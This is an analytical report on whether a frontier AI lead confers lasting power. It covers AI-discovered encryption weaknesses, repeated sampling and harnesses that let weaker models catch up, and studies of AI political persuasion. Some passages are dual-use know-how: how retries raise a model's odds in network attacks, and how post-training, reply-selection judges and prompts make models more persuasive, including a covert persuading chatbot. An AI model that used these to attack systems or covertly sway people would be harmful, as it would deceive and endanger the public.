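On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found encryption weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the mathematics. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but they did not mention a pause.

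Many people confused these findings with research that Anthropic had published on November 30. That research described a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind most of the new post-quantum standards. The attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Britain's NCSC, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the secret discovery concerned other algorithms. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NCSC's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid.

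### What is not public

Neither the companies nor the agencies have disclosed which algorithms are affected, how the attacks work, how much computing power they need, or exactly when the models found the weaknesses. It is also unknown whether Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weakness.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what outsiders have inferred. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people after receiving a briefing to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are at risk. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA told operators to remove that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA,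 thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

The NSA's list is weak evidence. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that none of the algorithms on it had approval for national security systems, so the agency may have been enforcing an existing rule. The NSA also suggested RSA with larger, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap, which it would be unlikely to do if it knew of a practical attack on RSA keys of every size.

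Cryptographers call a method broken when an attack needs clearly less work than the designers intended, even if nobody could carry it out in practice. The best published attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2^128 steps, which would take a computer performing a billion billion steps a second roughly ten trillion years. If a discovery reduced this to 2^110 steps, the attack would be about 260,000 times faster, but the same computer would still need 41 million years. A further reduction to 2^80 steps would cut the time to two weeks.

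These reductions are invented, but they show why the missing figure matters. A real mathematical weakness can be useless to its finder until another improvement makes it practical to exploit. VandeHei reports that the companies thought they could plausibly break encryption, which suggests that they are fairly close to doing so. However, "enough computing power" could mean a month on one company's machines or far more than anyone owns. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

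### How long a discovery stays exclusive

If an attack became practical, its holder could read messages that everyone else believed were private. A rival whose model was too weak to find the method would get nothing, which makes this one of the clearest cases for the view that the best AI confers power. But the holder would lose its exclusive access as soon as someone else made the same discovery, and would lose access to new messages once senders switched to encryption based on different mathematics.

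The exclusive period shortens as the number of capable rivals grows. Suppose each rival has the same chance of finding the weakness in any month, and would need 12 months on average. The exclusive period then averages 12 months with one rival and three months with four.

Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that these discoveries depend more on the general level of AI than on a rare insight, and that no developer will be the only one able to make them for long. The evidence would be stronger if both had found the same weakness. The two companies also have nearly equal models, so their results don't show how soon a weaker developer could follow. The best open-weight models trail public closed models by roughly three to seven months, but the models that found the weaknesses were not yet public.

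The official warnings may shorten the period further. Rival researchers now know that weaknesses exist, which mathematicians usually don't know when they start looking. They also know that the weaknesses are probably in the older public-key methods and that today's AI can find them.

Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. The agency claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the US, and it closely guards its code-breaking successes. If it did know, then a discovery of this kind once stayed secret for much longer, perhaps because few organisations had the people to repeat it. Whitehouse describes the discovery as new, which is weak evidence that the NSA did not know, but an agency keeping such a secret would probably not have told its allies.

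### Reading old messages

Changing the encryption protects only messages sent afterwards. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and store it until someone finds a way to read it. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA warned in December that adversaries are already doing this. NSA guidance from 2023 identified information that must stay secret for a long time as the most vulnerable.

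A recorded message is in danger if it has to remain secret for longer than it takes someone to develop an attack. Suppose someone can break today's encryption in 2030. A card number sent in 2026 will probably have expired by then. But an adversary who has a copy of a diplomatic message that should stay secret until 2051 will be able to read it 21 years too early, and the sender can do nothing now to prevent that. Forged signatures, by contrast, work only on systems that still accept the old method.

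A brief lead can therefore have lasting effects. A state that had sole use of an attack for six months could read years of stored traffic, and it would still know the names of its enemy's agents after others had caught up. A follower that had recorded the same messages could also read them once it discovered the attack, even if every system had since changed its encryption, but the leader would have learned the secrets earlier, when more of them were still useful. Both would need access to cables and networks to record the traffic, and even the best AI model could not replace those recordings.

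### The move to post-quantum standards

The US standards agency NIST published the first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, according to CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026). Governments had been preparing for quantum computers, but the replacement standards also avoid the weaknesses AI has now found. The main dates come from the NSA, an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, and the two companies' joint statement.

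| Date | What has to change |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems, with critical ones earlier |
| 2030 | The methods that the most important US government systems use to agree on keys |
| 2031 | Digital signatures in those systems |
| 2035 | All remaining systems of US government agencies |

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years later. NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods.

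These dates are far apart compared with the time one group would likely have the discovery to itself. If another group made the discovery by the end of 2027 and could afford to use it, a system that switched at the end of 2030 would be exposed for three years. Defenders with a few months' warning of a software flaw could patch it in time, but few large organisations can replace their encryption that quickly. Soghoian warns that a rushed change would cost more and could take important systems out of service.

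The new methods may eventually be replaced too. Anthropic's published research lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, which most of the new standards use. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, therefore considers the ability to change algorithms quickly more important than trust in any one of them.

### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that people can trust an encryption method only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that AI lets them try harder. She wants researchers to disclose dangerous discoveries carefully, but considers that a separate question from whether to look for them. In her view, nobody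 can keep mathematics inside one country or a few companies, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument approvingly in their joint statement, although both had reportedly paused their own work by then.

The case for restrictions is that replacing the world's encryption takes years, so even delaying an attack would leave fewer systems exposed. If American companies are ahead, their research may produce an attack earlier than anyone else would have, and a spy could then steal in a day what a rival would have needed years to find. Public models with the same skill would also give every customer that ability. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that the NSA is considering restrictions on such research. According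 to Faisal, they could include security clearances for researchers, limits on what commercial users can do, and a requirement to give the NSA a first look at any important finding.

Goldwasser is right that a pause in the US can't stop a capable rival that works independently. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a similar objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". A pause could still delay a rival that relies on stolen or published American work. How much it helps depends on which kind of rival the US faces, and public evidence doesn't show which it is. Defenders would also learn less about the methods they are about to adopt.

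Giving the NSA a first look at a finding would also shift the advantage from the company whose model produced it to the government. The agency could use the finding to protect American systems or to read other countries' messages, and outsiders could not easily tell which it had chosen.

### Factoring with known methods

Breaking a short key doesn't require new mathematics. In 2020, researchers used the open-source program CADO-NFS to factor an 829-bit number from the RSA challenge, a published list of factoring problems.

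Factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, by the usual estimate for the best published method. An organisation with enough machines could therefore attack 1,024-bit keys without the best AI model. The 2,048-bit keys in common use today would take more than 200 billion times as much work as the 829-bit number. More machines and better engineering won't make that feasible, though new mathematics might.

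## Making up for a weaker model with more computing and more copies

Extra computing power can make up for a weaker model on many tasks, though more machines won't break a 2,048-bit key. The owner of the second-best model can run it many times on the same problem, let it reason for longer, split the work among many copies, or build better software around it. Most of these methods need inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model rather than to train it. The better they work, the less advantage a lead in model quality gives.

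### The 2024 experiment

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave weak models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. Each model received the same instructions every time and saw none of its earlier attempts, so its answers differed only because language models choose their words partly at random.

The most realistic test was SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems from public software projects. The model has to edit a project's code, and the project's own tests then check whether the repair works. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 15.9 percent of the problems with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, at least one repair worked for 56 percent. The best system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43 percent with a single attempt.

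Five attempts were already enough to beat either of those stronger models running in the same software, and they cost much less:

| Model | Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

These models are long out of date, but the steeply diminishing returns they got from repeated attempts still matter. Each tenfold increase in attempts added about 17 percentage points. If that had continued, going from 56 to 73 percent would have taken 2,500 attempts at every problem.

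Whether a smaller model solves more problems than a larger one with the same computing power depends on the task. Brown and colleagues made this comparison with two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. The small one solved more problems on three tests, two of school mathematics and one of formal proofs. On competitive programming, the large one almost always solved more.

### How many attempts replace a better model

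Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent of each other. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time needs 12 attempts to match a model that succeeds 70 percent of the time on its first. Its chance of at least one success is 68.6 percent in 11 attempts and 71.8 percent in 12. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time needs 120 attempts.

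Whether repeated attempts are worthwhile depends on the price of each one. In the British hacking tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. Twelve DeepSeek attempts would cost $3.36, and someone who stopped at the first success would pay about $2 on average. For the price of one Claude attempt, someone could make 44 attempts at DeepSeek's price, which would give a model with a success rate of only 2.7 percent a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

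The owner of the stronger model can also repeat attempts. Two attempts at 70 percent each give a 91 percent chance of success, and the weaker model, at 10 percent per attempt, needs 23 attempts to match that. Apart from rounding, one attempt by the stronger model is worth about 11.4 by the weaker one, whatever the target success rate. The weaker model is therefore cheaper only if each of its attempts costs less than about one-eleventh as much as an attempt by the stronger model.

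Retrying works much better when a model can repeat part of a job instead of all of it. In the earlier example of a 32-step attack on a network, a model with a 93 percent chance of success at each step finishes about one time in ten. A second attempt at the whole attack raises its chance to 19 percent. If the model can instead notice each failed step and retry it once, its chance per step rises to 99.5 percent and it finishes about 85 percent of the time, for roughly 7 percent more work per step. A system around the model that catches errors early can therefore close a fairly small gap in reliability.

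### Problems that more attempts don't solve

The formula greatly overestimates the DeepSeek results. At a success rate of 15.9 percent per attempt, it predicts that five attempts would solve 58 percent of the problems and 250 attempts nearly all of them. The actual figures were 29.6 and 56 percent.

This happened because 15.9 percent is an average over problems that vary widely in difficulty. Imagine that a model succeeds 20 percent of the time on half its problems and never on the other half. Its average is 10 percent, from which the formula predicts that 12 attempts will solve 72 percent of the problems. They solve only 47 percent, and no number of attempts solves more than half. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that when the odds vary between problems, repeated attempts solve fewer of them than the formula predicts from the average, and success levels off at the share of problems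 that the model can solve at all.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the returns diminish so steadily. The chance of continued failure on any single problem shrinks as fast as the formula predicts, but the failure rate across a whole test shrinks far more slowly, because a few more attempts solve the easy problems and leave the ones with tiny success rates. The paper's method forecasts the results of many repeated attempts using a hundredth to a ten-thousandth of the usual computing power.

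When p is zero, (1 − p)^k equals 1 for every k, so the chance of success stays at zero. Brown and colleagues came close to observing this with Pythia, a family of eight old models, none of which solved a single competitive programming problem in 10,000 attempts. They suspect the models had seen too little code in training.

But a model that scores zero on a small test often has a low success rate rather than none. Gemma-2B, another small model, solved 0.02 percent of the same kind of problems with one attempt each and 7.1 percent with 10,000 attempts each. On a test with one attempt at each of 100 problems, it would have scored zero about 98 percent of the time. As a rule of thumb, n failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 3/n. Kimi K3 didn't gain full control in any of the 41 exploit tasks, which is compatible with a success rate of up to about 7 percent. Even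 10,000 failures on one problem are compatible with a rate of 0.03 percent. To find out what a patient attacker could do with a model, an evaluator has to give the model many attempts or use a score that credits partial success.

Many attempts can also fail for the same reason. A model that misreads an instruction or lacks a necessary fact will probably make the same mistake on the hundredth attempt. Varying the instructions or using several different models can help. AlphaCode, an earlier programming system that made up to a million attempts per problem, attached different labels to its attempts to make them more varied.

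### Picking out the right answer

A correct answer among 10,000 is useless to somebody who can't tell which one it is. Tests can check software and proof checkers can check formal proofs, but most questions have no such check. Brown and colleagues tried the usual substitutes on competition mathematics with the smaller Llama model, such as taking the most common answer or choosing the one a second model scored highest. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent, but the share for which any of these methods chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

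Majority voting fails here because repetition mostly adds problems on which the right answer is rare, and a rare answer never wins a vote. Some of the extra "correct" answers may also be luck. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27 to 57 percent on the same kind of mathematics with 10,000 attempts. Many of those problems have a small whole number as the answer, and the researchers only checked final answers. (They did read 105 correct solutions by the better Llama model to easier problems, and found sound reasoning in over 90 percent.)

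Selection has improved since 2024, though unevenly. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) had weak models write eight solutions to each software problem, and a model then compared them and chose one. This captured between 27 and 69 percent of the gain a perfect judge would have achieved, depending on which model wrote the solutions. Selection worked better on school mathematics, where comparing answers in pairs raised the score from 49.1 to about 76 percent, and a perfect judge would have raised it to 83.6. Scoring each answer separately worked less well, because with eight answers, two or more tied for the top score 93 percent of the time.

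In some fields, choosing among several attempts still adds little or nothing. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested four models on finding the right place to click on a computer screen. At least one of eight attempts was correct 5 to 11 percentage points more often than a single attempt was, but choosing the most central of the eight clicks changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points. In the cases where repetition could have helped, often only one or two of the eight clicks were right.

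Even an automatic checker is sometimes wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3 percent of problems had tests that gave different results for the same repair. For 35 of 122 programming problems, the tests rejected solutions known to be correct.

Wrongly accepting a bad answer does more damage. Suppose that a model keeps trying until the checker accepts something, that the checker always accepts right answers, and that it also accepts a fraction f of wrong ones. Each attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability p and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. Anything else leads to another attempt. The chance that the final answer is right is therefore

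p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Success rate per attempt | Checker accepts 10% of wrong answers | Checker accepts 1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so making more attempts can't improve the result. A weak model stays far behind a strong one if its checker is mediocre, but a nearly perfect checker closes most of the gap. A follower may therefore gain more from better checking than from more attempts.

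The same formula applies when a failed attempt can end the whole effort, for example by alerting the people who guard a network, if f is now the chance of that happening. With f at 20 percent, a model that succeeds on 10 percent of attempts eventually gets in 36 percent of the time, and one that succeeds on 70 percent gets in 92 percent of the time. Simulated networks with no active defenders allow endless retries, so weak models do better on them than they would on a well-guarded network. A bank transfer or a military order often allows only one attempt.

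### Longer reasoning in place of more training

A model can use more computing power on a single attempt instead of making many separate ones. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, detect some of their own errors and switch approaches before they answer. This reduces the problem of picking out the right answer, because the model gives only one.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* describes the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison of two ways to improve such a model, based on OpenAI's charts for a school mathematics competition. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20 to about 80 percent. A hundred times more compute for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that teaches a model to reason, raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the gain from inference through training alone would take 10,000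 times more training compute. The Epoch article warns against relying on this comparison because the charts have no numbers on the compute axis and only a few data points.

In Epoch's better-known estimate, which covers training as a whole, researchers Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson calculated in 2023 that a developer could use about 90% less training compute and keep the same performance by using 10 to 100 times more inference compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that using ten times more inference compute is often equivalent to using three to ten times more compute for the initial training.

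MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate holds up for today's reasoning models, which they were not writing about. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for limits on AI development.) To score 70 percent on a set of very hard science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens. Models with a tenth of that training needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. The difference in computing is probably smaller, since a model with less training is usually smaller and uses less computing per token. If it has about a third of the parameters, which is typical for a tenfold difference in training, it needs between four and five times as much computing to reach the same score.

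Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* estimates that extra inference compute can often substitute for training compute over only a few orders of magnitude, after which adding more helps less and less. A follower can make up for a tenfold shortfall in training compute this way, but probably not for a millionfold one.

A developer that can choose freely will use a lot of compute for both training and inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* calculates the split that minimizes total compute. If ten times as much training compute cuts inference compute by 90%, the developer should split compute equally between them. If about three times as much training compute achieves the same cut, two-thirds of the total should go to training. A leader that follows this rule already uses plenty of inference, so a follower that adds more is partly catching up with the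 leader's normal practice.

### Better software around the same model

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, has produced the clearest recent evidence on software. The model plays unfamiliar puzzle games on a grid of coloured squares without being told the rules or the goal. It scores 100 percent if it completes every level in no more moves than a typical human player.

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which puzzled the company because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the test software. After each move, the software discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of moves and short notes. Once that record grew too long, the software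 also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, the score on the public practice games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now tests models in two setups. The standard setup is the same for every company, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses each company's own tools for preserving reasoning and summarising long histories. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent in the adapted one. The table adds figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted Claude score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which appears to list each model's best result.

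| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Changing the software shifted every model's score by more than most of the gaps between models, and it changed which model came first. The gap between the best and worst scores shrank from 31 points to 2.5. Part of that narrowing is an artefact, because scores can't exceed 100 and a harder test might have spread the models out again. For a user who only needs these games solved, though, Gemini 4 Argon with the right software is better than Claude Fable 5.2 without it.

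This improvement did not need more computing power. GPT-6 Astra's best standard run cost about $26,000, and its best adapted run about $19,000. In the standard setup, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its score from 17.5 to 62.7 percent. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every level of effort, even with reasoning switched off. Much of the extra reasoning in the standard setup probably went into recovering what the software had discarded.

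Outsiders have raised the scores of older models even further. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a program that makes a model write each game's rules as code, test them against what has happened so far and use them to plan its moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 percent on the public games, against 13 percent in the official setup. The comparison slightly favors Schema, which replayed any game with a poor score at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. Developers can also study the public games while they build their software. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several other systems that scored 99 or 100 percent on those games, at costs from $400 to $2,986.

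The foundation's own contest is a harder test for a follower, because winning systems must be open source and run without an internet connection, which rules out the leading closed models. Faisal reports that a team called Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent. The team had taken an interim prize in the summer with a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python code (ARC Prize, 2026). Without special software, small models tend to score in the low single digits. Tufa's winning system is evidently in the same range as GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup, though its score doesn't prove it is better, because the contest may not have used the same games as the company tests.

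But good software is easy to copy, and the leader can use it too. The best models also need less help from human programmers. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, it built its own tools for each game, including a maze solver, a set of combat rules and a program that predicted the movements of guards. Software helps a follower most on a task with a fixed standard, where the leader gains nothing by exceeding it.

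### Dividing the work among copies

Many instances, or running copies of a model, can also work on different parts of one job. Two examples from 2026 come from mathematics. In October, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, produced it in 24 days. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* describes a similar team, led by one researcher, that took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

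Formal proofs suit this method unusually well. A long proof breaks into thousands of smaller statements, and an agent can rely on a statement that another agent hasn't proved yet, as long as its wording is fixed. The proof checker accepts or rejects each piece, so one agent's mistake doesn't spread unnoticed. Both projects used strong models, so they don't show how many copies of a weaker model could have done the same.

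Most work has some part that only one worker can do at a time, such as choosing a design or waiting for the result of a test. If that part makes up a share s of the job, n copies speed it up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a tenth of the work can't be split among copies, 36 copies finish eight times as fast as one, and even a million copies finish less than ten times as fast. If half of it can't be split, no number of copies can double the speed. These figures leave out the time copies spend coordinating, so real teams do somewhat worse. A stronger model can shorten the part that can't be split, which extra copies of a weaker model can't do.

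### Who has the computing power

All of this helps a follower only if it has the chips, because longer reasoning and more copies compete for the same machines. GovAI, a research centre in Oxford, points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if each copy needs more computing power to perform well, its owner can run fewer of them at once. GovAI expects this to make protecting a model from theft somewhat less valuable, since a thief without a large data centre could not get the model's best performance.

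A leader with more chips can train a better model and run more copies of it. According to Epoch's *Train once, deploy many*, doubling the number of copies doubles the output, and so does doubling the training compute, because the better model does the same work with less inference. A developer that doubles both uses twice as much compute and gets about four times the output, since it trains the model once and every copy benefits.

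Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute and a tenth of its chips for running models. By MIRI's figures, it needs 14 times as many tokens to answer each hard question to the leader's standard, though each token takes about a third as much computing. It can therefore answer only about 2 percent as many of these questions. That might be enough to plan one cyberattack or design one weapon, since a state can use the extra tokens on a single task, but it would not be enough to serve a whole economy.

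This is why the shortage of chips in China matters more than the modest gap between Chinese and American models suggests. The total supply is growing fast, though. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. The difference presumably came from running models more efficiently, which also helps a follower when the methods become public. A small company or a criminal group with an open-weight model doesn't need to own chips if it can rent them for a few days.

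## Political persuasion and the small return on a better model

Software tests and proof checkers can show which of a weak model's attempts worked, but nothing similar exists for a political argument. To find out how persuasive a model is, researchers have to let people read its messages or talk to it, then compare their opinions with those of people who did neither. In these experiments, larger models have persuaded people only slightly better than smaller ones. The instructions a model gets and the attention people give it often matter more than its size.

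### Single messages

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and AISI, led three large studies of this question. In the first, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), 24 language models wrote 720 messages on 10 American political issues. Each of the 25,982 participants read one message by a model, one by a human, or nothing, and then gave their opinion on the issue.

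A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points on average, but this gain mostly disappeared among the better models. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then the leading models, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. The researchers assumed that the two leaders had at least 300 billion parameters, which would make them more than 40 times Qwen's size. If so, the average trend would predict a gap of nearly five points.

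To look for an explanation, the researchers scored each model from 0 to 3 on whether its messages were readable, on topic and in favour of the right side. Models that scored 2 or less persuaded nobody, while the leading models all scored 3. After adjusting for this score, the researchers found no significant effect of model size. They had not planned this analysis, but it fits the comparison with Qwen. The smallest models failed because they wrote badly or strayed from the task, and once a model could write a clear message for the right side, making it larger added little.

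### Conversations

The second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 issues. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that tried to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. The paper reports 76,977 participants. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, gives more than 42,000, perhaps because some people took part more than once.

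Talking to a model moved opinion 41 to 52 percent more than reading a 200-word message from it. Argyle (2025) found little benefit from interaction in an earlier experiment, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

Ten times as much training compute added 1.6 points, with a 95 percent range from 1.1 to 2.1. At that rate, another five points would take more than a thousand times as much compute. The researchers found no reliable effect of size among models that companies had trained using their own methods. The table uses rough estimates of training compute.

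| Model | Training compute (GPT-4o = 1) | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.1 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in their post-training, the training a company gives a model after the initial phase. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. A lead in post-training can therefore matter for persuasion. In the spring of 2025, a campaign using the eight-month-old version would have been about a quarter less persuasive than one using the new version.

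Followers can do some of this training themselves. Hackenburg's team used more than 56,000 conversations to train a model to predict which reply would change someone's mind, then used it to select from at least 12 generated replies at every turn. This raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points to the stronger commercial models. Across the study, post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent and prompting by up to 27 percent. The best prompt told the model to use facts and evidence.

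However, the small model depended on a judge that was a version of GPT-4o. Open-weight models have since caught up with GPT-4o, so a follower could now build a judge without a closed model. Records of which conversations changed people's minds are harder to get. In the third study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the researchers withheld most of their transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

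### Why a better model adds so little

In the 2025 study, conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point gain in persuasion. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, it became more persuasive even though the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a lie when more of the claims were false. A frontier model's better knowledge probably makes it little more persuasive to an audience that can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

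There is also a limit to how much people's views will change. Another team had chatbots argue for one of the leading candidates before recent elections. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, the chatbots moved candidate ratings by ten points on average in Canada and Poland, but by only a little over two in the US. American voters probably had firmer opinions of their candidates, and a better model would have faced the same resistance.

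Leading models still differ noticeably in how well they persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with seven models and 19,145 people. In the second, the models argued against each participant's view on the minimum wage or on college tuition for illegal immigrants. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people taking its side by 16.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7. The gap between Claude and Grok is too large to be explained by chance alone.

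The prompt made a bigger difference than the choice of model. Across both issues, GPT-5 gained 20.4 points when told only to persuade and 11.0 when told to rely on information. Claude and Grok were 6.9 points apart on the same measure. The information prompt, which worked best in the British study, made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT-5 much less so. A campaign would therefore have to test its instructions on the model it uses.

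Chen and colleagues conclude that general progress in AI has made models substantially more persuasive. All four models in their first experiment beat campaign advertisements, which Claude 3.5 had only matched in an earlier experiment. But general ability doesn't explain the four models' ranking very well. Grok 4 was the least persuasive of them, even though it had scored about twice as high on a difficult test of expert knowledge as OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier.

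### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues published their third study in June 2026 and have since revised it. AI models competed with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

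The models won mainly by writing more. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, they did as well as debaters who had practised against the AI. This restriction lowered the models' performance by 4.2 points, again more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in training compute.

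Any model that can fill long replies with relevant claims gives a campaign this advantage over human volunteers. The study's models included GPT-4o, first released in 2024. The experiment was harder for the humans than a real campaign would be, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer.

The canvassers did even worse when the aim was to raise money. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

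Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, the conversations about Save the Children no longer had a detectable effect on donations. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before the vote, or repeatedly.

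### Reach and trust

All these experiments paid people for their attention. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

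The experiment varied how people encountered the argument but didn't vary the quality of the model. The topic may seldom have come up, and a chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't spend ten minutes arguing for its position. Part of the 21 points would probably fade, as the effects did in Hackenburg's study, so the lasting difference may be smaller. Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracies because chatbots can't force anyone into such a conversation.

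In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns used chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7 percent of the voters one campaign targeted replied.

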